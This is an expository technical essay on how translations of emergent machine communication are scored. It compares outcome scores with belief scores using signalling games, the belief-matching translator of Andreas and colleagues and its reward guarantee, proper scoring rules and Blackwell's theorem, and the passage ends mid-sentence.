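When Ann sees red, she sends X and Ben opens the switch. When Ben sees red, he sends Y and Ann opens it. Green works just as well, so all four kinds of episode succeed. But Ann closes the switch when she hears X, while Ben opens it when he hears X from her, so by the paper's definition her intent is never met.

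Pairs end up this way about half the time because they are learning two codes, one for messages from Ann to Ben and one for messages from Ben to Ann. Each code can settle in either of two ways, and nothing in the learning process connects them, so they match only by chance.

When a third agent arrives, it can't respond correctly to both Ann and Ben, because Ann sends X for red, Ben sends X for green, and the agents keep no record of who sent what. Reward across all runs ended the second phase at 0.80, and the runs that recovered were those where the original pair already used the signals the same way. It is a little unclear what success rate 0.80 represents. With rewards of 1 and −1, it would mean success in 90% of episodes, but Kondylidis and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, which would make it 80%.

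They also tried starting with three agents, with and without limits on who could interact.

| Starting population | Reward, end of phase 1 | Intent met, end of phase 1 | Change in phase 2 | Reward, end of phase 2 | Intent met, end of phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
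| Three, two kept apart | 0.99 | 0.50 | The two can interact | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The paper also reports a score for how closely the agents' interpretations align, but gives no formula for it. The score was 0.98 for the three agents that all interacted, 0.48 for pairs, and 0.68 for the restricted group of three. The paper describes 0.68 as the chance level for a group of that size.

Three agents that all interact agree because each hears from the other two. If Ben hears from both Ann and a third agent, Cal, and can't tell who is speaking, he can only succeed if they send the same signals for the same states. The same is true when Ann or Cal is the listener, so all three have to share one code. If Ann and Cal never interact, they still have to send the same signals for Ben to succeed, but Ben's own signals can differ from theirs. The same happened with four agents split into two pairs that could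 interact only across pairs, where alignment was 0.86 within pairs and 0.64 overall.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. They report that this also held with unequal rewards and with three states and three acts. The second condition seems stronger than necessary. Five agents in a ring, each interacting only with its two neighbours, would also have to share a code if they all used the same two signals. Each agent's two neighbours would have to agree with each other, and in a ring with an odd number of agents, these pairs connect everyone.

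### Did the agents misunderstand each other?

The paper's interpretation assumes that a speaker means by a signal what it would take the signal to mean as a listener. A follower of Lewis could reject this assumption. Ann sends X to Ben because the state is red, and Ben responds by opening the switch. In that direction, X has clear indicative and imperative meanings, and both are correct. Ben's messages to Ann form a second signalling system, which also works perfectly. Ann's habit of closing the switch when she hears X belongs to this second system, because she learned it from Ben's signals and doesn't use it when she speaks.

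A Spanish speaker and an Italian speaker might each understand the other's language but speak only their own. "Burro" means donkey in Spanish and butter in Italian. If the Spanish speaker says "burro" and the Italian speaker thinks of a donkey, they have understood each other, even though the Spanish speaker would think of butter if the Italian speaker said it. By the paper's definition, this exchange would be a misunderstanding.

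Planer and Godfrey-Smith divide theories of meaning into those that start from what the speaker is trying to convey and those that start from how the listener interprets it. "Intent met" fits neither group easily. It scores Ann's message by what she would do in another role, and these agents have no intentions about the listener's act to check that score against. The speaker has no information about which act is right or which one the listener chose.

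But Ann and Ben differ from the two Europeans, who know that they are using two languages. Kondylidis and colleagues point out that an agent can reach false conclusions if it assumes that everyone uses the signals as it does. Ann sends X when she sees red, and she earns a reward for closing the switch when she hears X. If she assumes that Ben also sends X for red, she will wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch. Ben will reach the same false conclusion if he reasons the same way. So the pair may not have misunderstood any single message, but any agent that treats the two codes as one will get the facts wrong.

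A human translator who compiled a single dictionary from only Ann's messages would make the same mistake, entering X as "red" and then mistranslating everything Ben sends. Pooling both agents' messages would make X look ambiguous between red and green, although neither agent uses it ambiguously. The pair's perfect reward would not reveal either problem, but checking each agent's use of the signals separately would.

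### The case for meaning as use

Someone who trusts outcome scores can reply that all of this assumes signals have a meaning beyond what agents do with them. Lewis described his signalling systems without mentioning meaning, then remarked that "nothing important seems to have been left unsaid". If a signal's meaning is just its use, a translation that supports all the same uses has lost nothing. Anyone who says such a translation leaves something out should be able to name a situation where the missing part would matter.

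This reply is strongest against the complaint that a coarse summary drops information. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine animals whose alarm calls get louder as the caller gets more agitated, while listeners respond only to whether there is a call. If callers are more agitated when a predator is closer, the loudness carries information about distance that no listener uses. A belief score would penalise a translation that left the loudness out. On the use-based view, loudness isn't part of the call's message, just as a hoarse voice isn't part of what a person says. An engineer might still want to know about the loudness, because a future listener could learn to use it. That is a reason to study the caller, but it doesn't show that the translation is wrong.

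Franke points out, however, that the use-based view is hard to state precisely. If speakers occasionally send the wrong signal by mistake, every signal is sometimes used in every state, so the set of states in which a signal is sent no longer identifies its meaning. Deception causes a similar problem. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. In Franke's simplified version, the flash comes from a real mate twice as often as from a predator, so a male's best response is to approach. "A mate is here" and "a mate or a predator is here" both lead to that response, and the second matches the current pattern of use more exactly. Franke prefers the first, because on his account a signal means a state only if its use in that state helps explain why the listeners' response evolved, and only the mates' flashes explain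 why males approach. This is still a use-based theory, but it relies on the signal's history, which no score of present performance measures.

Even someone who accepts that meaning is use has little reason to judge a translation by a single task. The English words in a translation have many uses outside a closed game, even if the machine's signal has none. In the shapes game, the translation "few" led to the right lever for the hexagon, but it was still false of the hexagon. A translation into English must fit how people use English, so an outcome score from one game covers only a small part of the use that, on this view, gives the words their meaning.

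A machine's uses for a message are rarely limited to a fixed set either. The cars in the driving game play on several maps and feed each message into a memory that affects their later moves, so a message that only determines whether a car waits at one junction may have a different effect at the next. Adding tasks narrows the range of translations that fit, and enough different tasks provably fix the listener's belief completely, which is a reason to train translators on several. But the proof only covers beliefs about a given list of states. Even with enough tasks to fix those beliefs, we could not distinguish Quine's rabbits from their parts, and we could detect Jones's mistake only if the list allowed for two different men.

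## Does preserving beliefs preserve outcomes, and does the reverse hold?

If a translation gives the listener nearly the same belief as the original message would have, a listener who acts sensibly on that belief will earn nearly the same reward. Andreas and colleagues prove a version of this claim and design their translator around it. The reverse does not hold for most single tasks, because a listener can earn the full reward while believing something false. It does hold if the translation must preserve the reward in every possible task.

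### Translating by matching beliefs

The translator chooses from a fixed list of phrases. For the driving game, the list contains every message that the human players sent more than three times. The translator computes the belief that a vector induces and the belief that each phrase induces, then picks the phrase whose belief is closest to the vector's.

In the junction example, a listener who receives the vector assigns a probability of 0.75 to the other car being in the junction. A listener who hears "close now" assigns 0.5, and the KL divergence from the first belief to the second is 0.131 nats. Suppose people also say "at the crossing" 60% of the time when they are in the junction and 10% of the time elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears this phrase assigns a probability of 2/3. The divergence falls to 0.016 nats, so the translator picks "at the crossing".

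The listener also has observations of its own, and a phrase can match the vector well in one situation and badly in another. Andreas and colleagues therefore average the divergence over situations. With $\beta(z, x_b)$ for the belief that message $z$ induces in a listener who observes $x_b$, the score for translating $z$ as $z'$ is

$$q(z, z') = \sum_{x_a, x_b} p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')\, D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big)$$

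The weight $p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')$ is proportional to $p(x_a, x_b)\, p(z \mid x_a)\, p(z' \mid x_a)$. A situation therefore gets a large weight if it is common, if agents often send the vector in it, and if people often use the phrase in it. The translation is the phrase with the smallest $q$.

Even the small driving game has too many situations to add up. If every square were road, 64 positions, four headings and 64 goals would give each car 16,384 possible states on one map, and the two cars about 268 million combinations. Andreas and colleagues estimate the sum from a sample instead:

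1. Draw a speaker's state and a listener's observation at random, as often as they occur together in the game.
2. Draw some other states that the speaker could have been in, given what the listener observes.
3. Calculate how likely the vector is in each of these states, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Do the same for the phrase. This gives two approximate beliefs over a short list of states.
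4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two beliefs, and average it over many draws.

The translator scores every phrase on the list this way and picks the one with the lowest score. In an example from slides by Andreas and colleagues, "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done". The method always returns a phrase, even if none on the list is close to what the vector conveys, so a user needs to see the score too.

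Belief matching can choose a phrase that few people use. Suppose most human drivers describe where they are relative to the other car, a few give coordinates, and the agents send coordinates. A translator that picks whatever people most often say in the same situations will choose a relative description. Belief matching will choose the coordinates, because how often people use a phrase overall doesn't affect the belief it induces. Andreas and colleagues prove this for cases where the groups of human players share no messages and one group's messages match the agents' exactly.

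### Why matching beliefs protects the reward

The guarantee, which Andreas and colleagues call Proposition 1, concerns a simplified game in which the speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and the reward lies between 0 and 1. If $q$ is at most $D$ for the translations in use, the translator lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

To see why, consider a single situation, so that the listener's own observations are fixed. Let $P$ be the belief that the original message induces, $Q$ the belief that the translation induces, and $\delta$ the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. Let $u$ be the best action under $P$ and $v$ the best action under $Q$, and write $R_P(u)$ for the expected reward of $u$ when the states are distributed according to $P$. $P$ gives the true probabilities because it follows from how the speaker actually uses its messages. The listener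 should therefore choose $u$, but the translation leads it to choose $v$.

Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, switching from $P$ to $Q$ changes the expected reward of any given action by at most $\delta$. This gives

$$R_P(u) \le R_Q(u) + \delta.$$

A listener with belief $Q$ chooses $v$ because $v$ looks at least as good as $u$, so $R_Q(u) \le R_Q(v)$. Switching back from $Q$ to $P$ can cost another $\delta$, so $R_Q(v) \le R_P(v) + \delta$. Together, these give

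$$R_P(u) - R_P(v) \le 2\delta.$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds $\delta$ above by $\sqrt{D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)/2}$ when the divergence is in nats. The loss in this situation is therefore at most $\sqrt{2 D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$.

The last step averages over situations. By Jensen's inequality, the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. For example, if the divergence is 0 in half the situations and 0.08 in the other half, the limits on the loss are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. Putting the average divergence of 0.04 into the formula gives 0.28, a looser but still correct limit.

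### What the guarantee is worth

To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, $D$ has to be at most 0.005 nats. This limit is strict, since with two possible states, lowering a probability from 0.55 to 0.5 already reaches it.

The table compares the guarantee with the largest loss that any task with rewards between 0 and 1 could cause. That loss occurs when two actions look equally good to the listener and it picks the wrong one.

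| Probability after the original message | Probability after the translation | KL divergence (nats) | Guaranteed limit on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction: 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Junction: 0.75 | 2/3 ("at the crossing") | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| Junction: 0.75 | 0.5 ("close now") | 0.131 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Hexagon: 1 | 0.5 ("many") | 0.693 | 1.18 | 1 |

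The limit is therefore close to the best possible in some cases. But once $D$ passes 0.5 nats, the limit is above 1, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. "Many" is the best translation of the hexagon by belief, but its divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much reward it can lose. A better proof wouldn't help, because a listener who hears "many" may pull the "small" lever every time and lose the whole reward.

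The guarantee also assumes that the listener chooses the best action for its belief. Andreas and colleagues call this a fairly weak form of rationality, since the listener only has to respond well to a given speaker. But people don't always choose the best action, and accurate information can then make them do worse. Suppose a driver should wait whenever the chance of a car in the junction is 0.4 or more, but waits only when it is at least 0.8. A vague message that puts the chance at 0.8 makes the driver wait. More detailed messages might put it at 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the driver then wrongly drives on in the 0.7 cases. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that better information can hurt exactly when the expected loss from a person's decision rule is not a concave function of their belief. A concave function's value at an average of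 two beliefs is never below the average of its values at those beliefs. The expected loss is always concave for someone who chooses the best action.

The result also requires the beliefs to be right, and in practice they come from fitted models. For the agents, Andreas and colleagues train an extra network to predict messages from the current observation alone, although the real agents also use their memory of earlier steps. A new driver may also understand "at the crossing" differently from the people who played the game. Andreas and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition about idealised games and test their translator separately on real ones.

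### A gap in the proof

The published proof weights the listener's situations inconsistently. Its average of the divergence gives extra weight to situations where people would use the phrase. Its reward calculation starts by weighting each situation by how common it is overall, and ends by weighting it by how common it is when the speaker sends the vector. Only the last weighting is right for the reward, because the listener loses reward whenever the translation misleads it, whether or not a person would have used the phrase there.

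An invented example shows that this can break the guarantee. The cars play on two maps equally often, and on each map the other car is equally likely to be in the junction or in a lay-by. On both maps, the agents send a certain vector whenever they are in the junction. The candidate translation is "at the bridge". On the first map the bridge is at the junction, and people say the phrase whenever they are in the junction and never in the lay-by. On the second map the bridge is at the lay-by, and people say the phrase whenever they are in the lay-by and also, by mistake, one time in a thousand when they are in the junction.

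On the first map, both the vector and the phrase make the listener certain of the junction, so the divergence is zero. On the second, a listener who hears the phrase gives the junction a probability of 1/1001, and the divergence is ln 1001, or about 6.9 nats. But people in the junction hardly ever say "at the bridge" on the second map, so that map has a weight of 1/1001 in $q$. This makes $q$ about 0.007, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.12.

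Suppose the reward is 1 for waiting when the junction is occupied or driving on when it is free. The listener receives this vector on the second map half of the time, and there the translation always makes it drive into an occupied junction, so the real loss on this vector is 0.5. Even if the agents' only other vector is translated perfectly, the average loss over both is 0.25.

The proof works if the score weights each situation by how often it arises when the speaker sends the vector, which is $p(x_b \mid z)$. In the example, each map then counts for half, $D$ is about 3.5 nats, and the guarantee holds. The mismatch also doesn't matter if the listener has no observations of its own, as in the shapes game. So the basic claim still holds, but a low score on the paper's formula doesn't establish it when a phrase changes meaning between situations.

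### Good outcomes without matching beliefs

For an ordinary task, preserving the outcome does not limit how far the beliefs can diverge. Calling the hexagon "few" does not reduce the reward on that message, even though the divergence between the two beliefs is infinite.

The score $q$ is strictly undefined here, because speakers of the two languages never use the two words for the same shape, so every weight is zero. A fitted model would usually give "few" a tiny chance of describing a hexagon. If that chance were one in a thousand, $q$ would be about 6.9 nats, and the belief-matching translator would still choose "many" over "few".

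A true translation can also have a large divergence without reducing the reward. In the game with eight shapes, the divergence for "a large one" is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If a translation earns the full reward, we can therefore conclude only that the listener's belief fell in the right decision region or on its border.

### A bet that separates two beliefs

Any two different beliefs lead to different actions in some task, which can be a simple bet. If two beliefs $P$ and $Q$ about the speaker's state differ, at least one state has a higher probability under $P$ than under $Q$. The listener's task is to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if the speaker is in that state, at a price between the two probabilities. A listener with belief $P$ will buy it, and a listener with belief $Q$ will refuse.

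For the hexagon, a ticket price of 0.75 makes the listener act differently on the original message than on "many". The listener starts with 0.75, and its reward is whatever it has at the end. If it understood the original message, it is certain of the hexagon, so it buys the ticket and ends with 1. If it heard "many", it thinks the ticket is worth 0.5, so it doesn't buy and ends with 0.75, which is 0.25 less. A listener who heard "few" also refuses at this price, and would still refuse at 0.25, when a listener who heard "many" would buy.

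The highest price at which a listener will buy the ticket is the probability it assigns to the hexagon. Nine bets at prices from 0.1 to 0.9 narrow this probability to a range of 0.1, and bets at every price, on every state, reveal the whole belief. If the listener would make the same choices in all of these bets after reading the translation as after reading the original message, both must produce the same belief.

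An approximate version also holds. If the total variation distance between two beliefs is $\delta$, some bet lowers the misinformed listener's expected reward by almost $\delta$. So if a translation never lowers expected reward by more than 0.05 in any task with rewards between 0 and 1, it has moved the belief by at most 0.05. But the KL divergence may still be infinite, as it is when the translation assigns zero probability to a state whose true probability is 0.01 and is otherwise accurate. In that case, the listener's expected reward falls by at most 0.02 in any such task.

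### From bets to scores for beliefs

Scoring probability forecasts poses a similar problem. A scoring rule assigns a score to the stated probabilities once the truth is known. It is proper if forecasters can expect their best score from stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect a worse score from stating any others.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) turns any task into a proper scoring rule by grading a belief on the outcome of the action that is best under that belief. No belief leads to a better action, on average, than the correct one, so no report has a higher expected score than an honest one. If the listener is rational, an outcome score is therefore a proper score for the listener's belief. But it usually isn't strictly proper, because different beliefs that lead to the same action get the same score.

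Scores that distinguish between all beliefs can be built by adding up the losses from bets at every price. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) attributes the general result, for events that either happen or don't, to Schervish (1989). The scores differ in how much weight they give to each price. The logarithmic score, whose expected penalty for a wrong belief is the KL divergence, gives a price $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, so prices near 0 and 1 count most. A listener who hears "many" for the hexagon wrongly refuses the ticket at every price from 1/2 to 1, and loses $1-c$ each time. The total is

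$$\int_{1/2}^{1} \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\, dc = \int_{1/2}^{1} \frac{dc}{c} = \ln 2,$$

which is exactly the KL divergence. A listener who hears "few" refuses at every price, so the integral starts at 0 and is infinite. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the same identity numerically on simulated forecasts, and the two sides agree to four decimal places.

The Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated probability, gives every price the same weight. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the calculation. The Brier penalty is 1/4 for "many", which amounts to an even guess, and 1 for "few", which is falsely certain. The logarithmic score also favours "many", but its penalty for false certainty is infinite.

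These results show a weakness in the simplest belief score, the probability that a reader gives to the speaker's true state. The score isn't proper, because a reader can raise it by being overconfident. When the original vector leaves a 0.75 chance of the junction, a reader with that belief scores 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 on average, but a reader who is wrongly certain of the junction averages 0.75. This does no harm in the shapes games, where the original message identifies the shape exactly. With vaguer messages, it would reward a translator for making its readers overconfident. The state-guessing test that Andreas and colleagues use doesn't measure confidence at all, because a reader makes the same guess whether it gives the likelier state a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

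*Informational Substitutes* (2017) points out that a scoring rule is itself a kind of task, in which the action is to state a set of probabilities. A single task can therefore determine the listener's belief if it is scored by a strictly proper rule, because each decision region then contains only one belief. Driving and pulling levers offer far fewer actions, so success in them leaves the listener's belief mostly undetermined.

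### Comparing whole translators

One translator may be better than another for some tasks and worse for others. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every task. He called a source of information an experiment, meaning anything whose result depends on the state, perhaps with some randomness. The speaker's messages and their translations are both experiments in this sense.

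Blackwell's theorem says that experiment A is at least as useful as experiment B in every decision task, whatever the prior probabilities and rewards, exactly when someone could produce B's results from A's without looking at the state. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes B as a noisy version of A. Sherman and Stein had proved an equivalence of this kind for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. Pruss (2025) traces the question of which experiment does better under every proper scoring rule to the same paper.

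If a translator sees only the message and not the state, even an ideal reader can't do better at any task with the translation than with a full understanding of the original. The translation is as useful as the original in every task only if the reader could reproduce the original messages from it, with the right frequencies in each state. "A large one" fails this test because nobody can recover the number of sides from it.

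In the game with three shapes, neither translator is better for every task, even for readers who know exactly how each uses its words. The false translator always reveals the size but not always whether there are few or many sides, and the truthful one does the reverse. Their ranking therefore flipped when the levers changed.

Nobody can test every task exactly, but the result still holds approximately when errors are small. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) describes an approximate version from 1964 by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) shows that with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest loss in any task from using one source instead of another equals the smallest possible error, in total variation distance, when reproducing the second source from the first. If an ideal reader of the translations loses at most 0.05 in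 every task, it could therefore reproduce the original messages to within 0.05 by that measure.

Blackwell's theorem measures how much information a text carries for someone who knows how the translator uses words. Suppose a translator swaps the words "hexagon" and "triangle". A reader who knows about the swap loses nothing in any task, so the translation is perfect by Blackwell's standard. An ordinary English reader would get every hexagon and triangle wrong, and a single bet at a price of 0.75 would reveal the error. Success across all tasks therefore shows that a translation is accurate English only if the reader takes the words in their ordinary sense.

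## What happened when the same translator was scored both ways?

Andreas and colleagues seem to have been the first to give translators of machine messages both kinds of score, in an experiment with the driving game. Their belief-matching translator had the best belief score and earned the most reward. A simpler translator also earned more reward than random messages did, although a listener could not tell from its translations which state the speaker was in.

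### Three translators and two easy games

Andreas and colleagues compared three translators:

- The random translator picks any message seen in training, with equal probability.
- The direct translator imitates ordinary machine translation and picks the message that most often goes with the original in the same situations. To find these pairings, Andreas and colleagues put a trained agent into states that already had human messages attached and recorded the vectors it sent.
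- The belief-matching translator picks the message whose belief is closest to the original's.

Each translator was tested in both directions. A simulated human read the translations of an agent's messages, and a trained agent received a human's words as a vector.

Two of the three games were reference games with two candidates. In one, the candidates are colours and the human messages are single words from a colour-naming dataset. In the other, the candidates are photographs of birds, and the human messages are the 50 most common two-word phrases in a set of written descriptions. Andreas and colleagues report how often the listener picked the target:

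| Speaker and listener | Translator | Colours | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Human to simulated human | None | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated human | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent to simulated human | Direct | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Agent to simulated human | Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Human to agent | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Human to agent | Direct | 0.70 | 0.55 |
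| Human to agent | Belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Belief matching beat the direct translator every time, by a wide margin when the listener was the simulated human and a narrow one when it was the agent. For one pair of birds, belief matching's best translations of one message included "large bird" and "black wings", and its best translations of another included "small brown" and "light brown". This suggests that the agents tell birds apart by size and colour.

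In the colour game, the simulated human did slightly better with translated agent messages (0.86) than with human ones (0.83). Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents had found a better strategy than people use and that the translation preserved it. The comparison is a little unfair to people, though, because the agents saw both colours and could choose a message that separated them, while the human words came from people naming colours outside the game.

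Each number in the table is both an outcome score and a belief score, because picking the target means identifying the speaker's state. In driving, the same move is right in many states, so the two scores can differ.

### The driving game

The 382 human driving games contain more than 2,000 messages and use five road layouts. Andreas and colleagues trained on 282 games and kept 100 for testing. To get an outcome score, they replayed one human's moves and messages from a recorded game while a trained agent drove the other car. The agent received translations of the human's messages. They call the replayed human "deaf" because the recording can't respond to anything the agent sends. The test therefore covers only translation from English into vectors.

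The belief scores below are for the same direction, with a model of the agent guessing the human's state from the translated message.

| Translator | Belief score | Reward | Share of games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Direct | 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Belief matching | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| None (two agents) | 0.85 | 1.93 | 0.71 |

The direct translator comes last on belief, below random messages. On reward it comes second, with about three quarters of the improvement that belief matching achieved over random. On completion it ties with belief matching. Anyone who chose a translator by completion rate alone would have seen no difference between one that informs the listener and one that doesn't. (The caption to the original results claims a higher success rate for belief matching than for the baselines. The main text more accurately describes completion rates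 as roughly the same.)

Andreas and colleagues don't explain why the direct translator helped. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that people mostly send messages near junctions and the vectors agents most often send there make a listener slow down. The direct translator would then make the agent slow down at about the right times without conveying where the other car was. Random vectors would make it slow down at the wrong times too.

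The completion rate also leaves little room for translators to differ. Agents that received random vectors still finished 64% of their games, while two agents sharing a code finished 71%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the agents sharing a code could respond to each other, but they suggest that most games didn't depend much on the messages.

### How much can 100 games show?

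The paper gives no error bars, so we can only estimate roughly how much of this is chance. If each test game counted once, the difference between completion rates of 0.64 and 0.67 is three games. Even if only those three games changed result, all for the better, chance alone would change all three in the same direction a quarter of the time.

For reward, the answer depends on how much rewards varied between games, which the paper doesn't report. If their standard deviation was 1, the difference between two averages, each over 100 separate games, would have a standard error of 0.14. That is as large as the direct translator's advantage over random, and nearly three times as large as belief matching's advantage over the direct translator. Replaying the same 100 games for every translator probably made the comparison more precise, but we can't tell by how much.

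The belief scores are more reliable. At more than five messages per game, the test games should contain about 500 messages. If every message were an independent trial, the standard error would be about 0.02, and a score of 0.45 would be a little more than two standard errors below chance. But messages from the same game aren't independent, because they involve the same driver and route. If we cautiously count each game as one trial, the standard error is 0.05, and 0.45 could easily be bad luck. The gap of 0.16 between belief matching and the direct translator is still more than two standard errors. In the other direction, with the simulated human as the listener, the direct translator also scored 0.45, and belief matching scored 0.57.

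So the direct translator probably gave listeners little or no information about the speaker's state, though it may not have been worse than random. Whether it improved the driving is less certain. If the extra reward was luck, the direct translator was bad by both measures, and the experiment is not an example of the two scores conflicting.

More runs would help, especially with newly trained agents that might develop a different communication code. Andreas, Dragan and Klein released their software with the driving data, and it logs reward and completion separately from the state-guessing results, so someone could repeat the comparison and add error bars.

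### Weaknesses of the belief score

When an agent speaks, the belief score depends on how closely the simulated human matches real people. Its guesses agreed with theirs 83% of the time for colours and 77% of the time for birds and for driving. When two readers disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, so with 77% agreement, real people could score up to 23 points higher or lower than the simulation. In the driving game, real readers could score anywhere from 0.34 to 0.80 with belief matching, where the simulation scored 0.57, and from 0.22 to 0.68 with the direct translator, where it scored 0.45. The extremes are unlikely, because the same side would have to be right in every disagreement, but the two ranges overlap a lot.

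The scores of 0.61 and 0.45 for human messages don't have this problem, since they involve no simulated human. They may still favour belief matching, because the model that guesses the state appears to be the one the translator uses to compute beliefs. The test would then grade belief matching on something close to the quantity it minimises. These scores also don't measure what a person would learn from reading an agent's messages. The driving experiment has belief scores for that direction but no outcome scores.

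A choice between two states is also an easy test for a coarse summary. In the game with eight shapes, suppose a reader is told "a large one" and has to choose between the true shape and one of the other seven, picked at random. The reader chooses correctly when the other shape is one of the four small ones, and has to guess when it is one of the three remaining large ones. On average the reader is right 79% of the time, even though the translation conveys only one of the message's three bits.

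Any belief score requires a record of the speaker's true state. A simulator keeps one automatically, but an investigator who has only the vectors that two cars exchanged can't compute the score.

Even with a full record of what the speaker observed, the score can miss what the speaker intends or wants. Suppose drivers approaching a junction say "after you" 40% of the time and "me first" 40% of the time, and say neither phrase anywhere else. Both phrases then give a listener the same belief about the speaker's position, so belief matching treats them as perfect translations of each other. But a driver who hears "after you" when the message meant "me first" will drive into the junction at the same time as the speaker.

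The guarantee from the previous section doesn't rule out this crash because it assumes that the reward depends only on what the two players observe and what the listener does. Here the reward also depends on what the speaker does next. If researchers added the speaker's next move to the list of states, the two phrases would induce different beliefs. The beliefs that Andreas and colleagues computed leave out the memory vector, where an agent might store a plan.

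### Accurate translations that fail in conversation

Translation between people can similarly keep a sentence's facts but lose its purpose or tone. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, measured how often this happens. They had ten systems translate lines of dialogue from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, across 5,624 scenarios. Four automatic metrics scored the quality of each translation, mainly its fidelity to the original. Separately, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the communication had succeeded, using about 16 yes-or-no questions written for each scenario. The questions covered meaning, purpose and tone, and social expectations such as the right level of politeness.

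In one example, an Indonesian speaker says that we can't change the past. One metric placed Google Translate's Korean version in its top quarter, but the judge found that the translation met only 2 of 23 requirements because it was too cold for a moment that called for warmth.

Haznitrama and Oh report how often the two kinds of score disagreed on translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the ten systems. Depending on the metric, 10.3% to 12.2% of the translations ranked in the top quarter met no more than 60% of the requirements, while 62.0% to 69.6% of those in the bottom quarter met at least 90%. The second result is less surprising given that this system met about 90% of the requirements on average, so many of its translations would score well on them however a metric ranked the translations.

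The metrics agreed with the judge much better when Haznitrama and Oh pooled all ten systems, because both detected the gross errors of the weak ones. Agreement within a single system fell as systems got better. Similarly, in the driving game, the two average scores might rise together across random and belief-matching translators even if the scores often disagree about individual messages. Andreas and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell how often a message led to the right action and a wrong belief.

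The rates from the conversation study are rough and don't transfer directly to machine messages. The fidelity metrics are not belief scores, and "success" is the opinion of a language model judge rather than the result of a task. About 18% of the judge's questions are about meaning, so the two kinds of score overlap. Native speakers of the target language agreed with 75.4% of the judge's answers, though they couldn't see the original text. Extending their answers to the whole dataset suggests that the judge was too harsh by up to 18.8 points in three of the four languages, so some apparent failures may have been good translations.

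### Success in the game and similarity to captions

The photograph game from Levy and colleagues offers a looser comparison. They trained agents on four versions, which differ in the nine wrong photographs shown beside the target. Levy and colleagues report how often the agents found the target and how closely the translated messages matched human captions, measured by BLEU:

| Wrong photographs | Target found among ten | BLEU |
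|---|---|---|
| Same category as the target, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Chosen at random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 |

The two measures rank three of the six possible pairs of versions in the same order and three in opposite orders. The version with the least successful agents has the second-best translations. The other three success rates are too close together to rank with confidence, but there is no sign that more successful agents send messages that are easier to translate.

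The success rates are for the agents' original messages. Levy and colleagues did not test whether the receiver could find the target using a translation, and in the version with ten giraffes it might well have failed. "A giraffe standing in a field" could match the target's captions closely but also fit most of the other photographs, so a receiver relying on it would do little better than guessing. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents in this version use features such as camera angle, background and the size of objects. Captions often leave these out, so a translation can score well against captions while missing the information the agents use to find the target.

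A smaller experiment suggests that many messages don't correspond to a single kind of object. Levy and colleagues took photographs with only one labelled concept each and checked which ones led to the same message. For 67% of messages, more than half of the photographs came from one broad group, such as animals, but only 23% of messages had more than 90% of their photographs in one group. A translation that always named the most common kind of object would therefore often be false.

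Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to compare the translations with the photographs. The best version scored 0.19, against 0.15 for translated messages from untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. The scores based on matching words in the captions correlated strongly with one another (0.72) but only weakly with the CLIP scores (0.26). A translation can therefore score well on one kind of measure and poorly on the other, even though both check whether it describes the right photograph.

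## Can a listener succeed without using what the message says?

Agents in the driving game completed 64% of their games when they received random vectors, so translation did not account for most of the outcome score. A listener can often act well using its own observations or its knowledge of which states are common. It may also respond to the arrival of a message, whatever the message contains. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing messages or swapping them for others.

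### An empty translation that scores 80%

Suppose the other car is equally likely to be in any of ten positions. In eight of them the listener should drive on, and in the two at the junction it should wait. The original message gives the car's exact position, but the translator always returns a blank text. A listener that knows these odds will always drive on and be right 80% of the time. The belief score is 1/10, the same as for blind guessing.

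A translator that scores 85% in this game has therefore gained only 5 of the 20 points available. If $E$ is the score with an empty translation, $T$ the score with the real one and $O$ the score with the original message, the share gained is

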